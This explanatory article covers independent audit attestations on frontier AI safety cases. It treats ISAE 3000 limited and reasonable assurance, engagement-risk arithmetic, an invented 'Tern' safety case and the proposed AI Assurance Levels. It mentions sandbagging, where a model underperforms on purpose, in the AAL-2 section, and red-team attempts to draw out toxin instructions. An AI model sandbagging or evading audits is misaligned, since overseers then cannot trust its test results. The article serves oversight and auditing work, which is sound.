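# Audit attestations on the safety of frontier AI models at release

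## What an audit attestation and a safety case are

An audit attestation is an independent party's signed conclusion on whether someone else's statement is free of material error, meaning error serious enough to sway the people who rely on the statement. In a financial audit, for example, a company's management prepares the accounts, an outside accountant gathers evidence on them and signs an opinion, and lenders who will never see the ledgers can then trust the accounts more. People who want audits of frontier AI have a similar arrangement in mind, in which the statement is the developer's case that a frontier model is safe enough to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

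The value of such a signature matters in late 2026 because leading developers and three US states have taken steps toward outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a White House accord of September 29 in which the developers promised such audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the states have laid a foundation for them in law. There is no known standard for an opinion on a frontier safety case.

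### The parties and parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have one set of standards for auditing accounts and another for everything else. The general standard in the second set is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for the profession worldwide. An auditor can use it, for example, for a sustainability report or a company's statement that it has complied with a law. A competent practitioner who is not an accountant may also use it if they follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the accountants' own, so in principle a firm of AI evaluators could use it.

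Under the standard, this work is an assurance engagement. The auditor gathers evidence and gives a conclusion meant to raise users' confidence in a statement measured against criteria. The auditor gives this conclusion at one of two levels of confidence, limited or reasonable.

An attestation involves at least three parties. The responsible party, which for a frontier model is the developer, answers for the thing under examination. The auditor examines it and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report, such as a regulator, an insurer or a government department about to build on the model. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor cannot also be the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work. The developer, however, may answer for the model, write the statement and hire the auditor. This is ordinary practice in attestation,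 though Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently seek ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

The developer may be one of the intended users but not the only one. Its board can count as a separate user from the managers who wrote the statement, because the IAASB allows for a supervisory board that seeks assurance on what the executives tell it. If many people will read a report, the auditor may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. The intended users of an opinion on a chatbot may therefore not include members of the public who read it.

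The subject matter of an audit is separate from the statement about it. In a greenhouse gas audit, the subject matter is a company's emissions, and the statement is the company's report of them. A clean opinion on that report means the figure is right, even if it is high. For a frontier model, the subject matter is the model, its safeguards and the staff who run them, and the statement is the safety case. An auditor who gives a clean opinion on a safety case comes close to vouching for the model itself, because the developer is claiming that the model is safe enough.

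Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the statement, which may be a statute, a standard, or the developer's own published rules. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might measure it by the number of complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases, and the results will differ even for the same customers. So the auditor must check beforehand that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable, and available to the intended users. A misstatement is any difference between the statement and what the criteria require, including omissions.

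Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the IAASB expects it to be persuasive rather than conclusive. As part of that evidence, the auditor must ask the developer for a written representation, a formal statement that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor then issues a signed and dated written report that identifies the criteria and the level of assurance, summarises the work, sets out each party's responsibilities and gives the conclusion. If suitable criteria or obtainable evidence are missing at the outset and nobody can supply them, the auditor must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

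All this is procedure that fits almost any subject, and ISAE 3000 contains nothing on what makes a model safe. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post from a firm that audits AI systems, argues roughly that the profession settled long ago what independence and a credible report require, but still lacks content specific to AI. Most standards work now under way covers related topics. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* lists an ISO/IEC document on benchmarking and red teaming language models, a European standard on AI risk management, and a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models. In the United States, the accountants' professional body has voted to seek comment on changes to its attestation standards, with sustainability and other emerging areas in mind (AICPA, 2026). The White House accord sets no detailed technical standards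 for what an auditor must test.

### Attestation and its neighbours

In an attestation, the developer measures its model and reports the result, and the auditor gives a conclusion on that report. For example, a developer might report that its model scored below a danger threshold, and the auditor would inspect the logs, rerun a sample of the tests and sign an opinion on the report. In a direct engagement, the auditor runs the whole test against the same threshold and presents the score with its own conclusion. Under IAASB's rules, if the auditor did the measuring, the developer cannot later turn the engagement into an attestation by attaching a note that accepts responsibility for the result. This rule is relevant to AI because developers often cite outside testers' findings in their own documents, as Brundage and colleagues note.

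A model evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model's properties. A laboratory that puts 200 virology questions to a model and publishes the score has done an evaluation. It doesn't have to examine anyone's statement or give an opinion. A red-team exercise is an evaluation in which the evaluators act as attackers. Ten specialists might spend a week trying to get a model to give instructions for making a toxin, then write up the attempts that worked. Both can serve as evidence in an attestation. BABL AI describes assurance as a layer above such testing, where an independent practitioner weighs the results and issues an opinion that others can rely on.

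Certification is a decision that a product or organisation meets a published standard, such as a named security standard for a developer's data centre. To issue a certificate, the certifier needs a settled list of requirements to check against. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on the steps in advance, and the accountant reports only the findings. For example, the accountant might compare 100 logged refusals with the developer's spreadsheet and report that 97 match, leaving the reader to decide whether that is good enough.

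The word "audit" is used more loosely in AI. Brundage and colleagues use it both for verifying a developer's claims, which is close to attestation, and for evaluating a company's systems and practices against standards, which can amount to a direct engagement. The accord has developers work with an external "auditor or evaluator", so a developer could apparently keep its promise with evaluations alone, without obtaining an opinion. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

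### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written argument in which a developer uses evidence to show, step by step, why its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method later spread to aviation, defence and other fields. Several of these industries had treated safety as compliance with design rules. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led critics to object that a developer could follow every rule without thinking through how its system might fail.

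*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. It also sketches an example for a current model, but explicitly does not claim that the example would suffice.

The claim, called the objective, is about an outcome. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. A claim that the developer used the best available tests would not qualify, because it is about process.

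The argument splits the claim into smaller claims and includes reasons why these are enough together. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The sketch uses what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below a set of limits.

The evidence includes evaluation results, a report from outside red-teamers, a record of how experts chose the limits, and a forecast of how much the model's abilities might increase with later enhancements.

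The argument holds only for a specific operating context, which covers who has access to the model, how they access it, and which safeguards are running. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. Once the model's capabilities exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

Safety frameworks and system cards are easy to confuse with safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and mitigating severe risks. It applies to all of the developer's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. The developer can build the case on the framework by showing that a model stays under the framework's thresholds or has the safeguards it prescribes. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must also justify the framework and explain why a model that satisfies it poses no unacceptable risk. A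 system card is a developer's published account of a particular model's risks, test results and mitigations. It may contain most of the evidence for a safety case, but it need not include the argument that the evidence is enough.

The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides whether to release the model, which may be the company's board or a regulator. An auditor's opinion is part of the review. It informs the decision but does not determine it, so a board could receive a clean opinion and still hold the model back.

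Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI are mostly written after training, to justify deployment, whereas in established safety engineering the case is developed alongside the system from early development until decommissioning. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout that process, not because test aircraft failed to crash. An auditor can trace such decisions through a case begun early, but may find little besides test results in one begun at the end. Safety cases also have longstanding critics, who think they give false comfort because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners believe it does.

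### An invented example: the Tern case

Suppose a developer wants to release a model named Tern. Under the developer's safety framework, no model may give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A novice is someone without laboratory training in biology, and help is meaningful if it makes success noticeably more likely than it would be with only textbooks and a search engine. The example and its figures are made up.

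| Name | What the developer claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | As released, Tern gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. | The four claims below |
| Capability claim | With its safeguards off, Tern scores below 50% on a 200-question test of laboratory problem-solving. | Test logs: 76 correct answers, or 38% |
| Threshold claim | A model that scores below 50% on this test cannot give a novice meaningful help. | Written judgement of a panel of biologists |
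| Safeguard claim | With its safeguards on, Tern blocks at least 99% of requests for dangerous biological help. | 1,984 of 2,000 test requests blocked, or 99.2%; an outside red-team report |
| Monitoring claim | Staff review every account that the safeguards flag within 24 hours. | A four-week trial: 60 of 60 planted accounts reviewed in time |

The operating context is public access to one fixed version of Tern through the developer's chat service and programming interface. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay private, and customers cannot train Tern further. If the developer retrains Tern or connects it to new tools, the safety case no longer applies.

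The developer supports the top claim in two ways. If the capability claim and the threshold claim both hold, they are enough to establish the top claim, because Tern has little of use to offer. The developer adds the safeguard claim and the monitoring claim in case the test understates what Tern can do. It argues that even then, the safeguards would stop nearly every dangerous request, and staff would soon investigate the accounts behind the requests the safeguards caught. Tern's system card might report the 38% and the 99.2% without explaining how the claims fit together.

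In an attestation, the developer is the responsible party, and its board and a regulator are the intended users. Tern, its safeguards and the monitoring staff are the subject matter. The safety case is the statement, and the framework supplies the criteria, including the 50% mark, the 99% blocking rate and the 24-hour limit. If the logs had contained 96 correct answers where the developer reported 76, that would be a misstatement. Leaving out a second test run with a higher score would also be a misstatement. The threshold claim, which is the developer's reason for believing that the 50% mark is in the right place, fits this structure less well, because an auditor cannot check that reason against a framework that only states the mark.

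## Limited and reasonable assurance

Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. Paragraph 12(a) of ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), defines both in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the statement contains a material misstatement.

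For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce engagement risk to "an acceptably low level in the circumstances of the engagement". The auditor then gives an opinion on how well the subject matter meets the criteria.

For limited assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk to a level that is acceptable in the circumstances but higher than for reasonable assurance. The auditor then reports whether anything came to their attention that made them believe the statement is materially wrong. They do less work, but must still plan it to reach a level of assurance that is meaningful in their professional judgement.

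### What the terms mean

Engagement risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean conclusion on a statement that is wrong, and the auditor tries to keep it low. An example would be if Tern's developer reported that the safeguards blocked 99.2% of dangerous requests, the true figure was 97%, and the auditor gave a clean conclusion. Engagement risk doesn't include the chance that Tern causes harm even though every figure in its safety case is right, or that the auditor objects to an accurate safety case. The IAASB also excludes the auditor's own business risks, such as lawsuits and bad publicity.

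"Acceptably low" has no numerical definition. Auditors can rarely reduce the risk to zero, and doing so would seldom be worth the cost. They test samples, rely partly on the company's internal checks, and seldom have conclusive evidence. People therefore often describe reasonable assurance as high but not absolute.

When the IAASB consulted on the standard, some respondents wanted words like these in the definition. Some thought the difference between "acceptably low" and "acceptable" was too subtle to show what the board intended. Others proposed calling the two levels "high" and "moderate". The board declined because neither it nor practitioners could state precise levels of assurance across a wide variety of subjects, as its staff explain in the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013). So the definitions fix only the order of the two levels, and an auditor of safety cases could not look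 up how much lower the risk has to be for reasonable assurance than for limited assurance.

Limited assurance must be at least "meaningful", which means the work must be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". It can range from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two auditors could both give limited assurance on the same safety case after doing very different amounts of work.

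The IAASB's guidance is that the worse the consequences for users if the auditor is wrong, the more assurance they need, and that in some cases only reasonable assurance will be meaningful. If a regulator lets Tern go on sale because of a mistaken conclusion about biological weapons, the consequences could be about as bad as any an auditor has to consider. An auditor may accept a limited engagement only if they expect it to yield meaningful assurance, so arguably they should refuse one on a claim like this. But the IAASB also lets auditors consider that users expect a limited conclusion quickly and cheaply. A board that wants a first outside check on a draft safety case might find limited assurance useful for that reason.

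Choosing limited instead of reasonable assurance does not make up for poor criteria. If the developer's framework is too vague for a reasonable assurance opinion, it is also too vague for limited assurance.

### How the work differs

The standard sets out many of its requirements in two columns, one for each level.

| Stage | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify areas where a material misstatement is likely | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
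| The company's internal checks on the statement | Consider the process that produced the statement | Evaluate the design of the relevant checks and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they are in place |
| Whether those checks work | Often no testing | Test them if the auditor relies on them or if other evidence would not be enough |
| Typical evidence | Fewer items; often more weight on interviews and on whether figures look plausible | More items; comparisons precise enough to expose a material misstatement |
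| If something looks wrong | Investigate until it is either unlikely to be a material misstatement or clearly is one | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned work |

To give limited assurance on the safeguard claim in the Tern case, the auditor might interview the engineers who ran the test, read the test plan, compare the 99.2% with the figure for the developer's previous model, and reread some of the transcripts. For reasonable assurance, they would reread far more transcripts and also examine how the developer checks its own scoring and whether staff carried out those checks.

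An auditor giving limited assurance can't ignore a warning sign. If a transcript marked "blocked" contains a useful answer, they have to keep investigating until they know whether the claim is materially wrong. They also can't give a clean limited conclusion just because they looked at very little and found nothing. The IAASB notes that an auditor may have too little evidence for any conclusion even when nothing suspicious has turned up.

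A few respondents to the consultation wanted to define limited assurance by a set list of procedures, which the auditor would carry out before reporting. The IAASB preferred to let the evidence determine the work, because a fixed list would not suit every subject. If a developer asks an evaluator to run five named tests and nothing more, the engagement is not limited assurance, because the evaluator must be free to add tests.

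### How the two conclusions read

Here are two clean conclusions on Tern's safeguard claim, modelled on the IAASB's examples. The first gives limited assurance:

> The developer claims that Tern, with its safeguards on, blocks at least 99% of requests for dangerous biological help, measured as the developer's safety framework prescribes. Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that this claim is not fairly stated in all material respects.

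The second gives reasonable assurance:

> The developer claims that Tern, with its safeguards on, blocks at least 99% of requests for dangerous biological help, measured as the developer's safety framework prescribes. In our opinion, this claim is fairly stated in all material respects.

An auditor giving reasonable assurance takes a position on the claim, while one giving limited assurance reports only that their work gave them no reason to reject it. Readers of a limited assurance report therefore need to know what the work was, so the IAASB ordinarily expects a more detailed summary of procedures in it. The auditor must also state in the report that the procedures were less extensive and the assurance "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

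Accountants sometimes call limited assurance "negative" and reasonable assurance "positive". The IAASB decided against these labels because they tend to understate the assurance a limited engagement gives, although it still requires a "positive form" of words for reasonable assurance.

An auditor who finds a material error that undermines the whole statement gives an adverse conclusion. In the IAASB's example, the auditor uses the same wording for limited and reasonable assurance, concluding that the statement does not present the facts fairly. If the error is more contained, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion, which is clean "except for" the matter they describe. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, for instance because the developer deleted the test logs, may have to disclaim a conclusion altogether.

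An auditor may also give conclusions at different levels of assurance on different parts of a statement. For Tern, the auditor could give reasonable assurance that staff reviewed all 60 planted accounts within 24 hours, and limited assurance on the blocking rate. Neither conclusion would cover the top claim that Tern gives a novice no meaningful help. A developer that advertised "reasonable assurance on our safety case" based on the conclusion about the 60 accounts would be misleading its readers.

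### What the sustainability standard adds

The IAASB has since written a more detailed standard, ISSA 5000, for attestations on sustainability information. It takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, and auditors may apply it earlier. It covers only sustainability information, so an auditor could not use it for a safety case, but it is still the best guide to how the board now thinks about limited and reasonable assurance.

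The board has kept the definitions almost word for word, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) shows. It has also kept the option for an auditor to present limited assurance on some information and reasonable assurance on the rest in a single report, according to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025).

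ISSA 5000 differs most clearly from ISAE 3000 in how auditors assess risk. ISAE 3000 requires a limited assurance auditor only to identify areas where a material misstatement is likely. Under ISSA 5000, auditors at both levels identify and assess the risks of material misstatement, but in different detail. In the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the limited assurance auditor does this for each disclosure, which is a piece of information on one aspect of a topic, while the reasonable assurance auditor does it for the assertions within each disclosure.

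The distinction carries over well to AI. Tern's 99.2% blocking rate would be a disclosure. It contains the assertions that the developer ran all 2,000 requests, scored each answer correctly, left no failed run out of the report, and tested the version it is about to release. An auditor giving limited assurance could ask where the blocking rate as a whole is likely to be wrong. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would examine the assertions one at a time, because each would need a different test for errors.

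New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) noted two further changes that the IAASB made late in drafting. First, the IAASB limited to reasonable assurance the requirement that auditors consider whether substantive procedures are needed for disclosures they consider material, even if the risk of misstatement looks low. Substantive procedures look for misstatements directly instead of testing the company's checks. The second change makes clear in the auditor's report that the auditor is not assuring the outcome of forward-looking information. In a climate plan, for example, the auditor can examine how a company prepared its forecast but does not promise that the forecast will come true. Much of a safety case is also forward-looking, because the developer uses test results to argue about what users will be able to do with the model later.

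The specimen reports include the same warning at both levels that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because fraud may involve collusion, forgery or intentional omissions. Even so, the auditor's aim at both levels covers both kinds of misstatement.

### The arithmetic of engagement risk

The IAASB divides engagement risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that the statement would contain a material misstatement if the company ran no checks on it. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or correct that misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. The auditor directly influences only detection risk, mainly by doing more or better work.

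Auditors often write the relationship as a product:

**engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

The standard lists the components but gives no equation or values. The IAASB regards weighing these risks as a matter of judgement, not precise measurement. All the numbers below are therefore illustrative.

The word "control" can cause confusion in AI audits. Tern's safeguards are controls on the model and part of what the auditor examines. Control risk, however, concerns the developer's checks on its own statement, such as having a second engineer rescore the transcripts before publishing the 99.2% figure. The IAASB acknowledges that control risk is a less useful concept when the statement is about how well a control works, as the safeguard claim is.

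In a hypothetical set of 1,000 safety cases, 800 would contain a material misstatement without internal checks, so inherent risk is 80%. The developers' checks catch and correct 300 of those and miss 500, so control risk is 62.5%. Any given safety case therefore has a 50% chance of being materially wrong when the audit starts. For simplicity, this example assumes that accurate safety cases always pass.

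| Outcome | Detection risk 10% | Detection risk 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate cases with a clean conclusion | 500 | 500 |
| Misstated cases the auditor catches | 450 | 300 |
| Misstated cases with a clean conclusion | 50 | 200 |
| Engagement risk | 50 of 1,000, or 5% | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| Chance that a clean conclusion is wrong | 50 of 550, or about 9% | 200 of 700, or about 29% |

The 10% column might represent reasonable assurance and the 40% column limited assurance, though the standard does not tie either level to these figures.

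People who rely on an audit care most about the last row. They have a clean conclusion in front of them and want to know how likely it is to be wrong. Engagement risk is a smaller number because it is a share of all the safety cases, including those the auditor rejected. If *p* is the chance of a material misstatement before the audit and *d* is the detection risk, the chance that a clean conclusion is wrong is:

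**pd / (pd + 1 − p)**

This chance depends heavily on how reliable the safety cases were before the audit. If only 10% of them were materially wrong, a clean conclusion would be wrong about 1% of the time with a detection risk of 10%, and about 4% of the time with a detection risk of 40%. If 80% were materially wrong, the figures would be about 29% and 62%. So the more thorough audit of a poor set of safety cases leaves the reader no better off than the less thorough audit of the set in the table.

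Auditors are supposed to compensate by working harder where the risk is higher. To hold engagement risk at 5%, they would need a detection risk of 10% when half the safety cases are wrong, but 6.25% when 80% are. This extra work helps, but a clean conclusion would still be wrong about 9% of the time in the first group and 20% of the time in the second. For frontier AI, nobody yet has a record of audited safety cases from which to estimate what share are wrong before the audit.

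The Tern logs illustrate detection risk. The developer counted 1,984 of 2,000 requests as blocked, and it needs 1,980 to reach 99%. If it wrongly scored five answers as blocked, the true rate is 98.95% and the claim is false. Suppose the auditor rereads a random sample of the 1,984 transcripts and recognises every wrong score in it. With a sample of 50, the auditor has an 88% chance of missing all five errors. Reducing that chance to 40% would take a sample of about 330, and reducing it to 10% would take about 730.

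The calculation assumes that the transcripts are genuine. If someone at the developer had edited them, the auditor could reread all 1,984 and still miss the problem. The errors that get past a developer's own staff may be the hardest for an outsider to spot, so an auditor who tests their methods on easy, planted errors will probably underestimate their detection risk. And if auditors sometimes reject accurate safety cases, a larger share of the cases that pass will be inaccurate. If they wrongly rejected a tenth of the accurate cases in the table, that share would rise from 9% to 10%.

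### "Reasonable assurance" in nuclear and medical-device law

Brundage and colleagues point out that the term "reasonable assurance" is also used in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where it implies a higher degree of confidence. In US nuclear and medical-device law, the term refers to the safety of the technology itself, not the accuracy of a statement about it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally had to find reasonable assurance that a reactor can run without endangering public health and safety before licensing it to operate. The regulator reviews a large safety analysis from the operator, but its finding is about the plant. It should refuse the licence if the plant is dangerous, even if the analysis is entirely accurate.

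Medical-device law works similarly. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, how much regulation a device faces depends on what is needed to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Under Food and Drug Administration rules, a device meets the safety part of this test if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. A device with serious side effects can therefore pass. An accountant who audits a statement doesn't weigh benefits against risks unless the criteria call for it.

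The two meanings are closest when a developer claims that its model is safe enough to release. Even then, the accountant judges the claim only against the criteria. In the nuclear and device examples, a public authority applies a legal test of safety, whereas Tern's developer wrote its own framework. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that the developer had followed that framework even if the framework were far too lenient.

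### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues built on the two accounting levels to propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) designed for frontier AI, which rise from limited to very high. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and the readiness dates are what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
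| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface; some non-public documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment soon |
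| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment soon |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in the verdict, whether good or bad, so an audit at a high level could in principle find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

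At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and do limited red-teaming. They can switch the classifiers that block harmful requests on and off, and they can see the model's intermediate reasoning. This lets them find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They can miss abilities that only a skilled tester would bring out, practices that differ from the documents, and anything the company hides. They might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a team could rerun the 200-question test on Tern, but it would probably not learn of an earlier run with a higher score if the developer didn't disclose it.

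The example conclusion at AAL-2 is that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. By this level, the auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They verify most or all aspects of the safety case and check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. They also look into sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability. They can catch negligence and companies that report only favourable results, so they would have a fair chance of finding Tern's missing test run. They can still miss undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in areas they did not sample. They assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

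At AAL-3, every activity of the company is open to examination unless there is a reason to exclude it. Auditors follow major decisions as they happen and check the company's records of computing power for undisclosed training runs. They could report, for example, that these records confirm there were no such runs above an agreed size. They should catch most concealment, but they depend on their monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone other than the audited company has to pay them.

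AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where the parties may expect each other to cheat. Several independent teams inspect facilities at short notice, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They might then conclude that a company has kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues think such verification could be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. They do not claim it would be infallible, because someone could invent a method of evasion that its designers had not considered.

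### Where the levels depart from the accounting scheme

AAL-1 corresponds only loosely to an accountant's limited assurance, although they share the name. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. AAL-1 auditors take the company's representations largely at face value, whereas ISAE 3000 requires even a limited assurance auditor to evaluate whether a representation on a material matter is reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. A careful AAL-1 team might do this anyway, but the AAL-1 label doesn't establish that it did.

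The conclusions may also be about different things. An ordinary model evaluation, with no developer's statement or agreed criteria behind it, could report that "We found no evidence that the system can help with cyberattacks." This sounds like limited assurance because it is in the negative form. Access to safety cases appears in the scheme only at AAL-2, so an AAL-1 team might never read the document that an attestation would give a conclusion on.

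The "moderate" level has no counterpart in accounting. During the IAASB's consultation, some respondents suggested "moderate" as a description of *limited* assurance, which Brundage and colleagues place one level lower. AAL-2 involves the kind of direct checking an accountant would want before giving reasonable assurance, but the auditor assumes that the company is not trying to deceive them. An auditor giving reasonable assurance sets out to detect material misstatements from fraud as well as from error. For a company-wide claim, reasonable assurance would therefore seem to require something nearer to AAL-3.

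The larger difference from accounting is that an AAL combines confidence with access and scope, which accountants keep separate, at least in principle. An auditor can give reasonable assurance on a very small claim, such as that Tern's staff reviewed 60 planted accounts in time. With good records, the auditor might verify this in a few days without seeing anything else at the company. In the AAL scheme, confidence rises with the share of the company examined, so the same work would look like AAL-1 or less.

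Brundage and colleagues combine them because they worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. Tern's public version could pass every test while employees use a more capable internal version with no safeguards. An accountant could give reasonable assurance on the public version without mentioning the internal one, provided the report's scope was clear. An AAL-3 auditor would be expected to find the internal version.

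Specifying access also removes some of the vagueness of limited assurance. The IAASB had to cover subjects as varied as greenhouse gas figures, legal compliance and customer satisfaction, and it gave that variety as its reason for not prescribing procedures. A scheme for a single industry can be more specific. If a developer reports only "limited assurance", the auditor may have done anything from a modest review to nearly a full audit, whereas with AAL-1 readers at least know roughly how long the work took and what the auditors could see.

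The drawback is that an AAL, unlike an accountant's conclusion, does not directly state how sure the auditor is of a particular claim. Two claims in the same AAL-2 audit could deserve very different degrees of confidence. For example, the auditors might have rescored every transcript behind Tern's blocking rate but interviewed only two of the people who monitor flagged accounts. Both claims would have the same overall level, and a reader would have to look in the body of the report to find the difference.

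## Which safety claims an auditor can attest

An auditor cannot give any level of assurance on some claims in a safety case, because no suitable criteria exist for judging them. One such claim in the Tern case is that the 50% mark is in the right place.

### What makes criteria suitable

The IAASB lists five characteristics that suitable criteria must have:

- Relevant criteria lead to information that helps the intended users make decisions. A rule about how quickly Tern answers questions would not help a regulator who is worried about biological weapons.
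- Complete criteria do not let the developer omit anything that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A framework that allows the developer to report only its most flattering test run is incomplete.
- Reliable criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Staff must review flagged accounts promptly" fails this test, while "within 24 hours" passes.
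- Neutral criteria lead to information free from bias. They would not be neutral if the developer chose the 200 test questions after finding out which ones Tern gets wrong.
- Understandable criteria lead to information that the intended users can follow.

The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, as long as they meet the users' needs and nothing suggests they are unsuitable. This presumption doesn't cover a developer's own safety framework, so the auditor has to assess whether the framework is suitable, and must reject it if the resulting report would mislead the intended users.

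The IAASB also considers it desirable for users to acknowledge that custom-made criteria suit their purposes. For Tern, the regulator could confirm that it accepts the 200-question test as a measure of what it wants to know. An auditor who discovers during the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable has to consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if they stay.

### Five claims about one model

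The claims below become more ambitious from top to bottom. The safety committee and the attack exercise are additions to the invented example.

| What the developer claims | Criteria | Who sets them |
|---|---|---|
| The safety committee approved Tern before release, as the framework requires. | The framework's rule on approval | The developer |
| Staff ran the 200-question test, and the safety case reports it as they ran it. | The written test plan; rules on what to report | The developer, or a standards body |
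| With its safeguards off, Tern scores below 50% under the stated test conditions. | The mark and the full test conditions | The developer, ideally with outside biologists |
| Tern's safeguards withstand 400 hours of attack by ten specialists. | The attackers' skill, time and access; a definition of success | The developer and the attackers, or a regulator |
| The overall risk of releasing Tern is acceptable. | A limit on risk; a method of estimating it | The developer at present, though arguably it should be a public authority |

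Two competent auditors would almost certainly agree about the committee's approval, because they would read the same minutes, compare the dates and confirm that the signatories were members. They would be likely to disagree only if the rule left room for judgment. For example, OpenAI promises in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework to publish information about its test results for major deployments. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) points out that OpenAI partly decides for itself which deployments are major. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether OpenAI had to publish anything.

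Auditors should also agree about whether Tern's developer reported its test accurately, because they can compare the report with the logs and the test plan. Completeness is harder to check, because if the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, every number in the report would still match a log. Suitable criteria would require the developer to report all three runs, or to state before the first run which one would count.

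The capability claim needs more detailed criteria because a model's score depends on how people test it. Suppose one auditor gives Tern a single attempt at each question and gets 38%, while another gives it a search tool and five attempts and gets 54%. They would disagree about whether Tern "scores below 50%". If the criteria fix the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring method, the two auditors should get similar scores. But the claim then covers only those conditions, and a person who wants a weapon can choose others under which Tern might do much better. The auditor can attest that Tern scored below 50% under the specified conditions. To attest that Tern can't help with laboratory work, they would also need criteria for inferring that from the score.

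Two auditors who read the attackers' records should agree on whether Tern's safeguards withstood a past attack, but a claim that the safeguards would withstand a similar attack is a prediction. Suppose each of the ten specialists independently has a 5% chance of finding a way through in the time allowed, which gives the team about a 40% chance of success. If two auditors each hired such a team, the teams would get different results about 48% of the time, even if neither auditor made a mistake. With sixty specialists in each team, the results would match more than 90% of the time, nearly always because both teams had broken through.

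For the last claim, the auditor would need a limit on risk and a way to measure the risk against it. "Acceptable" alone is too vague. A number, such as the limit of one in ten million a year in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, would be precise and easy to understand. But one auditor might estimate the risk from Tern at one in a hundred million and another at one in a hundred thousand, and there is no accepted method for deciding between them. The criteria would therefore fail on reliability. Most of the people at risk also have no say in where the developer sets the limit, and an auditor has no authority to choose it for them.

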